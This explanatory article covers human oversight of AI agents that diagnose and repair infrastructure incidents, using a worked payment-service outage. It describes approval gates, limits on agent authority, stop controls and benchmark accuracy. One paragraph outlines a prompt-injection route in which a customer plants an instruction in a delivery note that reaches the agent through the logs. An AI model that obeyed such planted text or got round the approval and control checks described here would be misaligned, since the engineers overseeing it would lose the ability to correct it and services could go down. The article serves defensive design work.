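# Human-in-the-loop decision making for AI agents that diagnose and repair infrastructure

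## Infrastructure incidents and the agents that work on them

In human-in-the-loop decision making, a machine does much of the work leading up to a decision and a person makes the decision. In computing infrastructure, the machine is now often an AI agent, a program that uses a large language model to pursue a goal over many steps. When an online service slows down or fails, the agent can search the system's records of its own operation, identify a probable cause and propose a repair. With the right permissions, it can also carry out the repair. Human-in-the-loop design determines at which of these steps the agent must stop and wait for a person to decide.

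When something breaks, the on-call engineer usually responds. This is often a site reliability engineer (SRE), a software engineer who specialises in keeping services running. The job is getting harder because any code change can break something, and the number of changes is set to grow. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), Google's account of its own practice, describes engineering organisations that aim to quadruple their volume of code changes with the help of AI. On-call engineers already face more alerts and monitoring data than they can comfortably go through during an outage. Agents can take on some of this work. Google runs one that repairs minor incidents on its own but asks a person before critical operations. However, an agent's wrong action can do more damage, more quickly, than a human operator's mistake, so it matters whether the agent or a person decides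 what to do.

### A payment release goes wrong

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example of how an incident develops. A shop's checkout service calls a payment service. A new release of the payment service keeps objects in a cache, a store of data in memory for quick reuse, with no size limit. Memory fills up, and the program stalls more and more often for garbage collection, which automatically frees memory it no longer needs. Payment calls slow down, checkout retries them, and the retries add traffic to the already slow service. Latency, the time a request takes, rises until checkout misses its objective.

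*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, explains both feedback loops in this story. Garbage collection uses processor time, which slows requests. More requests then sit in memory at once, so the program has to collect garbage more often. Engineers call this the "GC death spiral". In the retry loop, rejected requests return on top of new ones. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which come back a second later, so it then receives 10,200 and rejects 200, then 300. Even if the original traffic falls to 9,000, the overload may continue, because rejecting requests also takes work.

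Google's *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of the same book, defines an objective as a target for an indicator, which is a measured quantity such as latency. For example, an objective might be that 99% of calls finish in under 100 milliseconds. Teams do not expect to meet an objective all the time, so they also set an error budget, the rate at which they may miss it. Zhao and colleagues define an incident as a period in which a service violates an objective or credibly threatens to. The payment incident can therefore begin before any customer notices.

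Several other easily confused terms come from the same survey. A fault is a condition that can produce wrong behaviour, here the cache without a limit. An error is the wrong internal state that results, here the excessive memory use. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from its specification. The latency alert is only a symptom, and the impact is the orders that customers abandon.

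### From detection to learning

Zhao and colleagues divide incident handling into six stages: detection, triage, localization, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. Each stage produces a different output, and a system that does one stage well can still pass poor input to the next.

Detection establishes that the service is behaving abnormally, when the problem began, and how severe it is. It depends on telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself: metrics (numbers over time), logs (records of single events) and traces (the path of one request through many services). It also depends on which number is monitored. Google describes a system in which a typical request took about 50 milliseconds while 5% of requests were twenty times slower, and an alert on the average would have detected no change all day. Garbage-collection stalls are likely to affect a minority of requests first, so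 an objective for the slowest few percent of requests would catch the payment incident earlier than an objective for the average.

In triage, a person or an automated system groups related alerts into one incident, judges its severity and finds it an owner. One fault can set off alerts in several services. In the payment incident, the checkout team may well be called first, although the fault is in another team's release.

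Localization ranks the services, machines or recent changes most likely to contain the cause, such as the payment service's latest release. Diagnosis explains the mechanism, for example that the new version never removes anything from its cache. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes the work as repeated guessing and testing, in which the best tests support one explanation and rule out another. For instance, if heavier traffic rather than the new release were filling the memory, payment servers still on the old version should fill up too. The chapter also recommends looking at whatever changed last. This is good advice, but it can be less useful when a leak is slow, because memory might take hours to run out and several unrelated changes may have gone in since the one that caused the leak.

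Diagnosis aims to find the root cause, which Zhao and colleagues define as the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on. In the payment incident, this is the release. The root cause need not be the first event in time or the component with the most alarming graph, which could easily be checkout. There may also be more than one root cause, and a checkout service that retries without limit is arguably another.

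Mitigation restores service, whether or not it removes the root cause. Engineers measure it by mean time to mitigate, the average time from the start of an incident to the restoration of service. They often work from a runbook, a written procedure for a known kind of incident. The payment incident offers two obvious mitigations:

- **Restart the payment servers.** This empties the memory and brings relief, but the faulty version starts filling it again at once.
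- **Roll back the release.** Returning to the previous version removes the cause.

Rollback is probably the better choice here, but it has a drawback that grows with the pace of change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes have followed the bad one, going back to the last good version may also remove bug fixes and security patches. They recommend more targeted tools, such as switches that turn off a single feature. Restarting also has risks. Google lists the GC death spiral among the cases where a restart may help, but warns that restarting can shift load onto other servers and advises trying it on a few servers first. A restart also erases the memory that would have shown which objects were piling up.

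Google tells engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as they can before looking for the root cause. However, its chapter on cascading failures tells them to identify the source of the cascade before restarting anything. The two instructions are compatible if engineers diagnose just enough to choose a mitigation that won't make things worse. In practice, the stages overlap, and mitigation often comes before a full diagnosis.

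Even after the rollback command succeeds, Zhao and colleagues do not consider recovery complete until latency is back within its objective and the queues that built up behind the payment service have returned to an acceptable state.

Learning means using the verified outcome to prepare for future incidents, for example by adding a test, improving a monitor, revising a runbook, or writing a postmortem (an account of what went wrong and how to prevent it). After the payment incident, a team might cap the cache, alert on steady memory growth, and give checkout a retry budget. In Google's example of a retry budget, a process can retry 60 times a minute, after which it lets requests fail instead of retrying them.

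### What makes a program an agent

Automation in this field is much older than language models. The simplest kind is a script, which performs steps written in advance. A script that restarts any payment server short of memory would keep the shop open, but it would not trace the problem to the release, so the restarts would continue all night. A more sophisticated kind, the prediction pipeline, feeds telemetry to a trained model and returns an anomaly score or a ranked list of possible causes. But it follows the same steps for every incident, and a person still has to connect the symptoms, work out the cause and choose a response.

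An agent chooses its next step based on what it has just learned. In the payment incident, it might begin with the latency alert and query traces, which show that the delay is in payment calls. It would then check the payment servers' memory use, see it climbing, and request the list of recent releases. If the evidence still fitted two explanations, it could look for a measurement to distinguish them, or stop and escalate to a person. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the same distinction in December 2024 between workflows, in which language models and tools follow code paths set in advance, and agents, in which the model directs its own process. The distinction is blurry in practice. Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic if it has at least two of four properties: an explicit goal, a lasting record of the investigation or its hypotheses, repeated selection of observations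 or tools, and a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence.

They also give the idea a formula. With words in place of their symbols, it reads:

*next decision ~ π (candidate causes, observations so far, dependency graph, operational knowledge, tools, permissions)*

The dependency graph records which services rely on which. π stands for the agent's policy, which turns these inputs into a decision. The tilde means that the decision is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same evidence can lead to different decisions. The decision may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. An action must belong to the set that the agent may take at that moment without a new human decision. More evidence cannot enlarge that set, even if it makes the agent's diagnosis more certain.

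This is the main reason agents raise a question about human oversight that scripts mostly did not. Engineers can read a script before it runs, and when they approve it, they approve everything it will do. An agent chooses its steps during the incident, so engineers cannot review them beforehand. Some of the human judgement that used to go into writing the automation must therefore be applied during the incident or set in advance as limits on what the agent may do.

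### Tools, read actions and write actions

A language model by itself only produces text. It affects other systems through tools, which are functions the surrounding software lets it call, such as "search these logs" or "roll back this service". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates two properties that people often treat as one and call "autonomy". The first is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. The second is how freely it can decide what to do. For example, an agent may be completely free to decide how to investigate but unable to change anything, while an agent that follows a strict procedure may still be able to delete a database.

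The most important distinction among infrastructure actions is between reading and writing. A read action, such as fetching a graph, searching logs or listing releases, only observes the system. A write action, such as a restart or a rollback, changes the system's state. A mistaken read action usually wastes time, while a mistaken write action can make a slow checkout stop working entirely.

Google has built both a system that only investigates incidents and one that can also act on them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe AI Alert, a system that cannot change anything. It intercepts an alert before it reaches the engineer, spends about two minutes querying monitoring systems, logs and change records in parallel, and attaches its findings with links to the source data. AI Operator also investigates, then selects a mitigation and either proposes or executes it, depending on the case. Investigation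 alone can still help engineers. When Google tested a related feature, which gives engineers a probable cause and suggests how to verify it, mean time to mitigate fell by 10%.

Read and write actions are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Zhao and colleagues place test tools, such as those that run health checks or replay traffic, between the two, but replayed traffic adds load to a system that may have no spare capacity. Google notes that turning on more detailed logging can worsen a latency problem and leave the engineer unsure whether the fault or the logging is the cause. A diagnostic step that alters the system is a write action, whatever its purpose. The distinction is also easier to enforce with narrow tools than with broad ones. Some agents operate a whole computer through its screen and keyboard, and can use the same click action to open a page or restart a server.

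### Three positions for the human

The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes three ways a person can oversee an agent. A human in the loop decides before the system acts, like an official who signs a benefits decision drafted by software. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, such as automated fraud detection, and can step in. A human in command sets the system's purpose and limits, reviews its results and can suspend it, but does not decide or watch each case. When nobody intervenes directly in the system's operation, people are usually said to be "out of the loop".

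In the payment incident, a human in the loop would receive the agent's proposal to roll back the release, and the agent would wait for their answer before acting. A human on the loop would see the rollback begin and could halt it. A human in command would have decided weeks earlier whether the agent may roll back payment releases, and might not be watching when it does.

In the second position, watching is a safeguard only if the action is slow enough to interrupt or easy enough to reverse. For example, a person may have time to stop a rollback that starts on a few servers, but not a restart of every server at once. In the first position, a person's approval adds little protection if they do not understand the system or lack the authority to refuse.

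The meaning of "on the loop" varies between sources. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives much the same definitions, describing the human on the loop as a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary. But Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, uses the term for engineers who build and improve the specifications, checks and guidance that steer coding agents. In the Spanish portal's terms, this role is closer to being in command, and it does not require anyone to watch the agent work.

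A single incident can also involve all three positions, because each applies to an action rather than to the agent as a whole. A team could let its agent read any telemetry under a standing policy, restart one payment server while the on-call engineer watches, and roll back the release only after that engineer approves.

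## How the work is divided between agent and human

Rolling back a payment software release first requires choosing which graphs to look at, interpreting them, and deciding that a rollback is better than a restart. A team can give any of these tasks to an agent and keep the others.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying out that action. Each function can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different degree.

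In the payment incident, acquiring information means fetching the traces, memory graphs and release list, and analysis means linking the memory growth to the new release. Choosing an action means deciding between a rollback, a restart and perhaps a switch that turns off the new cache, and carrying it out means running the command.

A team that is new to agents might let the agent fetch and interpret data freely, leave the choice of action to the on-call engineer, and have the deployment system perform a rollback when the engineer presses a button. A single autonomy score would hide that execution is almost fully automatic here while the choice is still manual.

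The four functions affect one another, though. If the agent never fetches the list of releases, the engineer sees only that servers are running out of memory and will probably choose a restart. The engineer formally makes the choice, but the agent has narrowed it. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes human work rather than just replacing it. Here, an engineer who no longer searches the logs has to judge whether the agent searched them properly.

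### Authority and capability

An agent can be far more capable than a simple script and still have less authority to act. A script that restarts any payment server short of memory reads only one number and cannot distinguish a memory leak from heavy traffic, but it can restart servers at any hour without human approval. An agent that can trace the leak to the line of code responsible might have read-only access.

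An agent's authority level is the most it may do without a new human decision. Zhao and colleagues classify systems this way, by the strongest behaviour each performs without asking. The classification does not depend on the model's size, the fluency of its explanations or the number of agents working together.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a review procedure that the oil company ExxonMobil has built around the same separation. Reviewers rate each agent from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what it is allowed to do. The capability rating limits the permission rating, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. Reviewers then judge whether the risk is acceptable based on the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is too high, they lower the permission rating. If it is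 still too high at A1, where the agent runs only when a person calls it for a single task, the application needs to be redesigned.

One of the company's systems, for example, finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out a repair from a general request (C4), but a person approves consequential actions (A3) because a badly judged backfill job, which reloads missing data, can corrupt the systems that use the data. A second system answers engineers' questions about oil wells, where staff must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 and may only give advice (A2). Engineers can check a data repair against the original source and reverse it, but they cannot undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment down a well.

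Zheng and colleagues also rate the capability of the whole system rather than its parts. Each component of the data-repair agent is only C3, but the agent gets a higher rating because its components can together find a gap, diagnose it and fix it. The same would apply to an incident agent that combines tools for log search, diagnosis and deployment, none of which looks very powerful alone.

The ceiling on authority is less convincing for ordinary automation. Read literally, it would limit the restart script to A1 because the script cannot reason. Yet operators can reasonably let such scripts run unattended, because they know exactly what a script will do. Zheng and colleagues themselves allow that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, which seems the better rule. An agent should therefore also not gain permissions just because it gets a new model. If a vendor upgrades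 the model behind the payment agent, the agent may diagnose leaks better, but it should still need the same approval to roll anything back.

### Two scales with the same numbers

Google and Zhao et al. each describe five levels, numbered 0 to 4, but define them differently.

| Level | Google | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People investigate, approve and carry out every change. | A program scores or ranks data that people give it. |
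| 1 | The agent investigates and suggests. A person approves and carries out any change. | The agent summarises and recommends. A person selects the evidence and carries out any change. |
| 2 | The agent investigates, and can carry out a change after a person approves it. | The agent chooses its own queries but changes nothing. |
| 3 | The agent acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations. | The agent prepares or carries out a limited action that a person has explicitly approved. |
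| 4 | The agent manages whole incidents, including unfamiliar ones, and changes its plan as it goes. | The agent detects problems, investigates, and carries out reversible actions that people approved in advance. |

The scales differ because they divide different parts of the range of autonomy most finely. Papapanagiotou and colleagues set Google's levels according to which operational functions no longer need a person: monitoring, investigation, approval, execution and, finally, directing the whole response. The survey uses three of its five levels for systems that cannot change anything, distinguishing a program that ranks the data it is given, an assistant that works from evidence a person selects, and an investigator that selects its own evidence.

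Suppose a company adopts the survey's scale and allows any level 2 agent to run on its payment systems, since level 2 agents on that scale only read. An engineer then installs an agent that its vendor rates at level 2 on Google's scale. This agent can roll back releases. It should wait for approval first, but the company may not have set up an approval process because it expected level 2 agents to make no changes.

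Other scales add to the confusion by numbering human approval differently. ExxonMobil puts it at level 3, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names its five levels after the user's role, puts the "approver" at level 4. The more important difference from Google's approver is that the agent may ask for help only when it reaches a failure or a high-risk state. The paper leaves open how to detect consequential actions that the user did not list in advance. If the agent has to recognise the danger itself, it may underestimate the risk and so fail to request approval. An approval gate is safer, because software outside the model holds the write action until a person decides.

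It is clearer to name levels after what they permit:

- **Read-only:** the agent may query the system and recommend actions, but cannot change anything. This covers Google's level 1 and the survey's levels 0 to 2.
- **Approval-gated:** the agent may prepare a write action, which goes ahead only after a person approves it. This is level 2 for Google and level 3 in the survey.
- **Bounded autonomy:** the agent may carry out a fixed set of actions, under set conditions, without asking each time. This is level 3 for Google and level 4 in the survey.

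Google's level 4 goes beyond all of these, since the agent could devise a response to an incident that nobody had planned for. Google's AI Operator has less authority. It is approval-gated for critical operations and has bounded autonomy for minor incidents.

Whether an action such as a restart needs approval can also change during an incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe control software that checks each request from AI Operator before it takes effect in production. If the agent asks to act without approval, the software sends the request to an engineer when it finds a raised risk score or an unusual state in production.

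### What researchers have evaluated

Zhao and colleagues used their scale to audit 22 systems built on language models. They rated each system by the strongest behaviour its developers had tested, even if its design allowed more. Fourteen systems give advice, six investigate on their own but only read, and two make changes within fixed limits. They found no evaluation at the approval-gated level.

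Some of the 14 advisers look more advanced than their rating. In mABC, specialised agents vote on the cause of a fault, but they follow a fixed procedure and work from evidence given to them. Another adviser generates playbooks, scripts that could repair a live system, but its developers tested only whether the scripts worked, so the auditors counted it as an adviser. By contrast, RCAgent, part of a workflow at Alibaba Cloud, chooses its own diagnostic tools as it goes and counts as a read-only investigator.

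Nissist and STRATUS are the two systems that make changes. Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and leaving the rest to the on-call engineer. Its developers studied it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS can reverse its own changes and has run only in test environments. No controlled study has measured either system's results in production.

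Approval-gated agents are in use, although the audit could suggest otherwise. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a mode that waits for a person to approve its actions. The survey's selection rules largely exclude such products. Zhao and colleagues searched academic databases and preprint collections up to August 2026. They accepted papers that described a method or an industrial system in enough detail and reported an evaluation or a design framework, and they excluded claims found only in marketing. These rules are sensible for a survey of research, but companies usually describe their products in documentation and white papers.

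*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a second survey, covers network operations as well as cloud services. It has the same gap and acknowledges that some company systems appear only in engineering reports or product documents, or nowhere at all. Among 13 operational systems, it counts one read-only assistant, seven that diagnose faults with tools, and five that can propose or make limited changes. It finds no system that runs the whole cycle of detection and repair with broad authority and independent checks.

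The five systems in this last group cannot fill the gap at the approval-gated level, because the group combines systems that draft a change with systems that carry one out. Four of the five carried out actions, mostly in controlled settings, but none tested the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

The exact counts also depend on judgement. Zhao and colleagues describe Nissist's execution as semi-automated in one place and automatic in another, and a different auditor might have put it at the approval-gated level. With only two systems above read-only, reclassifying one would change the counts considerably. The broader pattern, that most published systems read and few write, is better supported because both surveys found it.

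The gap probably also has a practical cause. A benchmark can run an agent hundreds of times with nobody present, which suits systems that only read and systems that act alone. An approval-gated agent needs people to approve its actions, so a realistic test takes up the time of engineers who know the service. The shortage of research matters because other teams may well copy Google, which starts its agents at the approval-gated level before allowing them to do more. Google's white paper gives no recovery or error rate for AI Operator. The time savings it reports come from tools that mainly inform engineers, such as dashboards that gather evidence for a specific incident, which cut mean time to mitigate by about 44% for the incidents they support.

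### Writing down who does what

An authority level limits the agent, but it does not settle who does everything else. Bilal and colleagues propose that each level come with a written contract, which they express as

*C = (T, R, G, U, B)*

*T* is the set of tools the agent may use, and *R* is the evidence it must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts. *G* is the set of gates it cannot bypass. *U* covers how a change is introduced, reversed and recorded, and *B* sets budgets for time, cost and risk. The tools fall into three groups, for reading, proposing and executing. An agent with no tools for executing could still draft the rollback of the payment release, but it could not apply it.

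The contract describes the agent's role well but does not name any people. An on-call team also needs to record who selects the evidence, who decides what went wrong, who authorises the action, who executes it, who verifies the result and who may stop everything.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every agent to have its own identity, separate from any engineer's account, so that an agent cannot perform actions reserved for people and the logs show whether an agent or a person acted. If the payment agent used the on-call engineer's login, the log would record the agent's rollback of the release as the engineer's.

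Google also lets AI Operator decide what to do but not run commands on production directly. The agent sends its plan to the control software, which confirms that there is an open incident, looks for conflicting actions and simulates what the action would change (a dry run). These checks follow fixed rules and apply equally to requests from people. They can catch an error in the agent's reasoning before it affects the payment service.

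The team should make a specific person responsible for verifying a repair, because it is easy to assume that someone else has done it. For the payment service, an automated check of latency and queues can handle most of the verification, but the team should decide beforehand which measurements would show that the repair worked. Otherwise, the agent that proposed the repair may end up judging whether it succeeded.

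Google gives its engineers a "Red Button" for stopping agents. It can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw permission to act without approval across all systems. Agents that lose this permission can still investigate and make proposals, which may be what engineers want during a large outage. Many other products offer less control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents of various kinds and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. On some business platforms, the only choices were to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. An engineer worried about one payment agent might hesitate to stop it if that would also shut down agents working on other incidents.

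In the payment incident, bounded autonomy might mean that the payment team's lead has already allowed the agent to roll back any release that is less than a day old and did not change the database.

| Role | Read-only | Approval-gated | Bounded autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects evidence | The agent, with further queries from the on-call engineer | The agent, with further queries from the on-call engineer | The agent, which must include the checks that the policy requires |
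| Concludes what went wrong | The on-call engineer, using the agent's diagnosis | The on-call engineer, who accepts or rejects the agent's diagnosis | The agent |
| Authorises the rollback | The on-call engineer | The on-call engineer, for this rollback only | The team lead, through the policy |
| Executes it | The on-call engineer, through the deployment system | The deployment system, after approval | The deployment system, after checking the policy's conditions |
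| Verifies recovery | The on-call engineer | An automated check of latency and queues, which the on-call engineer confirms | The same automated check, which alerts the on-call engineer if it fails |
| May stop everything | The on-call engineer | The on-call engineer | The on-call engineer for this agent, and the head of operations for all agents |

Even the read-only agent needs someone who can stop it, because a flood of queries could slow down a service that is already struggling.

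The largest change in the table is who authorises the rollback. Under bounded autonomy, the team lead authorises it in advance by setting the policy. Zheng and colleagues observe that once people stop approving individual steps, failures tend to come from mistakes in the goals and limits they set. Suppose the agent rolls back a release that meets every condition, and the rollback removes an urgent security fix. The team lead, rather than the on-call engineer, approved that action by writing a policy with no condition about security fixes, so the lead should be responsible for correcting it.

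The policy also has to cover incidents that fall outside its conditions. If the faulty payment release had changed the database, the agent would need approval to act, as in the approval-gated column. The on-call engineer would then have to take over an investigation already under way. When AI Operator escalates an incident, it posts its full investigation history to Google's incident platform so that the engineer does not have to start again.

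## How an agent gathers evidence and reaches a diagnosis

An engineer who takes over an investigation from an agent, or must approve its proposed repair, needs to know what the agent observed, what it inferred and which explanations it ruled out. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent produce a record of its investigation rather than a single answer. The record should separate facts from inferences, include how uncertain the inferences are, and list the tests that could still distinguish the remaining explanations. An agent can do nearly all of this with read actions, so the method is much the same at every authority level.

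### Turning records into evidence

Suppose a new payment release starts going out at 11:00. By 14:20 it has reached 12 of the 20 payment servers, and an alert goes off because the slowest checkout requests have exceeded their response-time target. The agent can search many log lines, measurements and traces, but most are of little use on their own. An observation like "payment is slow" lacks the server, the time and the normal speed for comparison.

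Zhao and colleagues call the remedy grounding. A grounded fact specifies the entity, the software version, the time interval, a baseline for comparison and the source. For example, an agent might report that payment calls from checkout averaged 900 milliseconds between 14:10 and 14:20, across both versions of the payment service, compared with 60 milliseconds at the same time the day before. If the agent attaches the query behind these numbers, an engineer can rerun it.

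A baseline keeps the agent from treating an error that checkout has logged harmlessly for months as part of the incident. The version helps it recognise when a log message changed only because developers reworded it in the new release, not because the software behaves differently.

Choosing the wrong time window can lead an agent to the wrong diagnosis. If the agent looks only at the hour before the alert, it will not see that memory use began to climb at 11:00, and it may blame something that changed at 13:30. *STAR* (2026), a method for repairing failed investigations, starts from an "evidence package" that defines the time window and the services and machines under investigation, and contains an indexed list of evidence. An error in an early stage can bias later stages until the agent corrects it and reruns the investigation from that stage.

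The agent also has to keep track of what data is missing. Tracing systems often record only a sample of requests, clocks on different machines are out of sync, and a server frozen by garbage collection may stop reporting. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording such gaps explicitly. Otherwise, the services with the best monitoring tend to look the most suspicious because they produce the most evidence.

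Some telemetry also contains text that outsiders wrote. A customer could type an instruction aimed at the agent into a delivery note, which the checkout service might copy into an error log. Text can mislead without hostile intent too, such as an old error message that names the wrong database as the cause. The agent should treat everything it reads in telemetry as data about the incident and never as instructions, and the software around it should keep telemetry separate from instructions. An attacker who fools the agent can cause a wrong diagnosis, and may be able to cause an outage if the agent has write tools.

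### Three queries in the payment incident

Before its first query, the agent writes down three possible explanations: the payment database is slow, customer traffic is unusually heavy, or the new payment release is faulty. For each explanation, it will record the evidence for and against, the symptoms left unexplained, and the observation that would best distinguish it from the others. This makes the agent less likely to base every later query on the first plausible idea.

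**Query 1** compares traces of slow checkout requests with traces from yesterday. Nearly all the extra time passes inside the payment service, but its database calls take no longer than usual, which is strong evidence that the database is not causing the slowdown.

**Query 2** fetches the payment service's memory use and request count for the last hour, averaged over all 20 servers. Both are rising, and there are 30% more requests than yesterday. This result fits both remaining explanations. A faulty release could fill the memory, but so could heavy traffic, because more requests would be in memory at once. The extra requests might come from new customers or from checkout retrying its failed calls.

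The agent now needs a query for which the two explanations predict different results. Splitting memory use by software version would be a good choice, since heavy traffic should fill the memory of all 20 servers, while a faulty release should affect only the 12 that run it. Searching the logs for garbage-collection warnings would be a poor choice, since both explanations predict many of them.

Bayes' rule makes the difference precise:

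*odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the release is faulty) ÷ P(result if traffic is heavy)*

Suppose a faulty release and heavy traffic start out as equally likely explanations. If the chance of finding garbage-collection warnings is 0.9 under both, finding them leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If the chance that only the new-version servers fill up is 0.9 with a faulty release and 0.05 with heavy traffic, seeing this happen moves the odds to 18 to 1 in favor of a faulty release, a probability of about 95%. A query can therefore return hundreds of relevant log lines without advancing the diagnosis, if those lines are equally likely under both explanations. The agent doesn't need to calculate the odds, and in practice the probabilities would be guesses.

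**Query 3** splits memory use by version. Servers on the new release use 91% of their memory and the others use 47%, although each server receives about the same number of requests.

| Explanation | After query 1: traces | After query 2: memory and traffic | After query 3: memory by version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment database is slow | Contradicted: database calls take their usual time | Contradicted | Contradicted |
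| Customer traffic is unusually heavy | Possible | Supported: 30% more requests | Contradicted: old-version servers handle the same load with normal memory use |
| The new payment release is faulty | Possible | Supported: memory use is rising | Strongly supported: memory is filling only on servers with the new release |
| *Still unexplained* | Why the payment service is slow | Whether traffic or the release is filling the memory | What is filling the memory, and where the extra requests come from |

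The third result is convincing only if the two groups of servers are otherwise alike. If the release had gone first to machines with half the memory, the same pattern could appear even if the release had no fault. The agent can check for such differences with one more query. It should also count checkout's retries to see whether they account for the extra requests.

### Conclude, continue or escalate

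The agent could also read the code changes in the release, or ask for a snapshot of one server's memory to see which objects are piling up. Whether it should do so before reporting depends on the decision the diagnosis supports. The evidence against the release is already enough to propose a rollback, whereas a developer who wants to fix the code needs to know about the cache. A good conclusion at this point would be that the new release is filling the payment servers' memory, for reasons not yet known. The agent should also warn the engineer that a rollback, like a restart, will erase the evidence in memory.

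Suppose instead that memory had filled equally on both versions while customer orders stayed flat. None of the three explanations would fit well, and the agent would have to find new ones or escalate to a person. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on whether the evidence distinguishes between the explanations. The agent's stated confidence can help it decide when to escalate, but only if that confidence is calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

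People can step in before the agent gives up. Google's AI Operator displays its reasoning as it works, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the on-call engineer can comment on each step or redirect the investigation. An engineer who knows that a big sale started at noon could tell the agent and save it several queries.

Letting an agent investigate for longer does not reliably help. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,000 investigations by nine agent frameworks (the software that organises a model's queries and reasoning). Among frameworks that run one query after another, investigations that ended in a wrong diagnosis took more rounds on average than successful ones, by up to 11.4. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark for incident diagnosis, found a similar pattern across models. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and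 scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Harder incidents take longer, so the length may not cause the errors. Still, a team can reasonably limit the number of queries and have the agent escalate when it reaches the limit.

Researchers disagree about how freely an agent should choose its queries. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, three general-purpose frameworks with open-ended search identified the right service in 78% to 80% of cases. Five frameworks designed for root cause analysis did so in 43% to 53% of cases with the same model. One of these, OpsAgent, made no queries of its own and reasoned from data that other software had prepared. *EviRCA* (2026), however, calls open-ended exploration costly and unstable. It uses fixed rules to detect and extract evidence, and a language model only for the final reasoning.

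The three open-ended frameworks do use far more tokens (small pieces of text) than OpsAgent, at least 1.5 million per case compared with 83,000. But with the cheaper model, that came to about 20 cents per case, which is trivial next to the cost of an outage. Structure can also help when it guides the search but leaves the agent free to look elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues cite Flow-of-Action, a system that follows written operating procedures and located 64% of faults, compared with 35.5% for a similar agent without them. A sensible compromise would be to require a few checks, such as listing recent releases and comparing versions, and let the agent choose the rest.

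### How often the diagnosis is right

Reported success rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as success. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, used 500 incidents in which researchers had caused the faults deliberately, so they could reconstruct how each fault spread. Averaged over 11 models, the agents:

- named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases
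- connected that service to the symptom by a verified causal path in 61.5%
- identified the exact set of root causes in 20.7%.

The gap between the first two figures means that in about one in five cases where an agent named a correct service, it failed to establish how the fault had spread. This can lead to the wrong repair. For example, if an agent correctly names the payment service but wrongly blames its database calls, the engineer might add database capacity instead of rolling back the release. The much lower figure for the exact set also matters because an agent that finds the faulty release but misses checkout's unlimited retries has found enough to restore service, but checkout could still overload payment next time.

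Lu and colleagues found the same gap between naming and explaining. They tested the nine frameworks with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus on 500 faults in an open-source train-booking application, and ran one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well. The share of cases with the right service ranged from 42.6% to 90.0%. To measure the explanations, they compared each agent's map of how the fault spread with one that people had checked:

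*link score = 2 × links in both maps ÷ (links in the agent's map + links in the true map)*

A perfect map has a link score of 1. Even when the agent named the right service, no configuration averaged more than 0.67. Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Sonnet raised the share of cases where it named the right service from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the link score in those cases only rose from 0.66 to 0.67. As models improve and name the right service more often, engineers who approve repairs may come to trust explanations that have hardly improved.

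ThinkDepth.ai was much more accurate on long causal chains when it used the stronger model, Sonnet. With Qwen, its accuracy fell from 85.5% when the cause was two steps from the symptom to 57.1% when it was five steps away. With Sonnet, its accuracy stayed between 85.7% and 96.8%. The payment incident is easy by this standard because the fault is only one step from checkout.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's benchmark is stricter. Its 59 tasks use snapshots of incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. An agent scores zero if it misses any root cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that are real causes. For example, if the payment release and checkout's retries were both root causes, an agent that named only the release would score zero, and one that named both plus a database that wasn't a cause would score two thirds. Claude Opus 4.7 led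 with 47% in May 2026, though its answers may still have been useful where it lost points, and newer models have come out since.

Scores on these tests go out of date quickly. The best result Zhao and colleagues list for the original OpenRCA benchmark, which has 335 failures, is 11.34%. LLM Stats' tracker page, *OpenRCA*, now lists 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, the only model it tracks.

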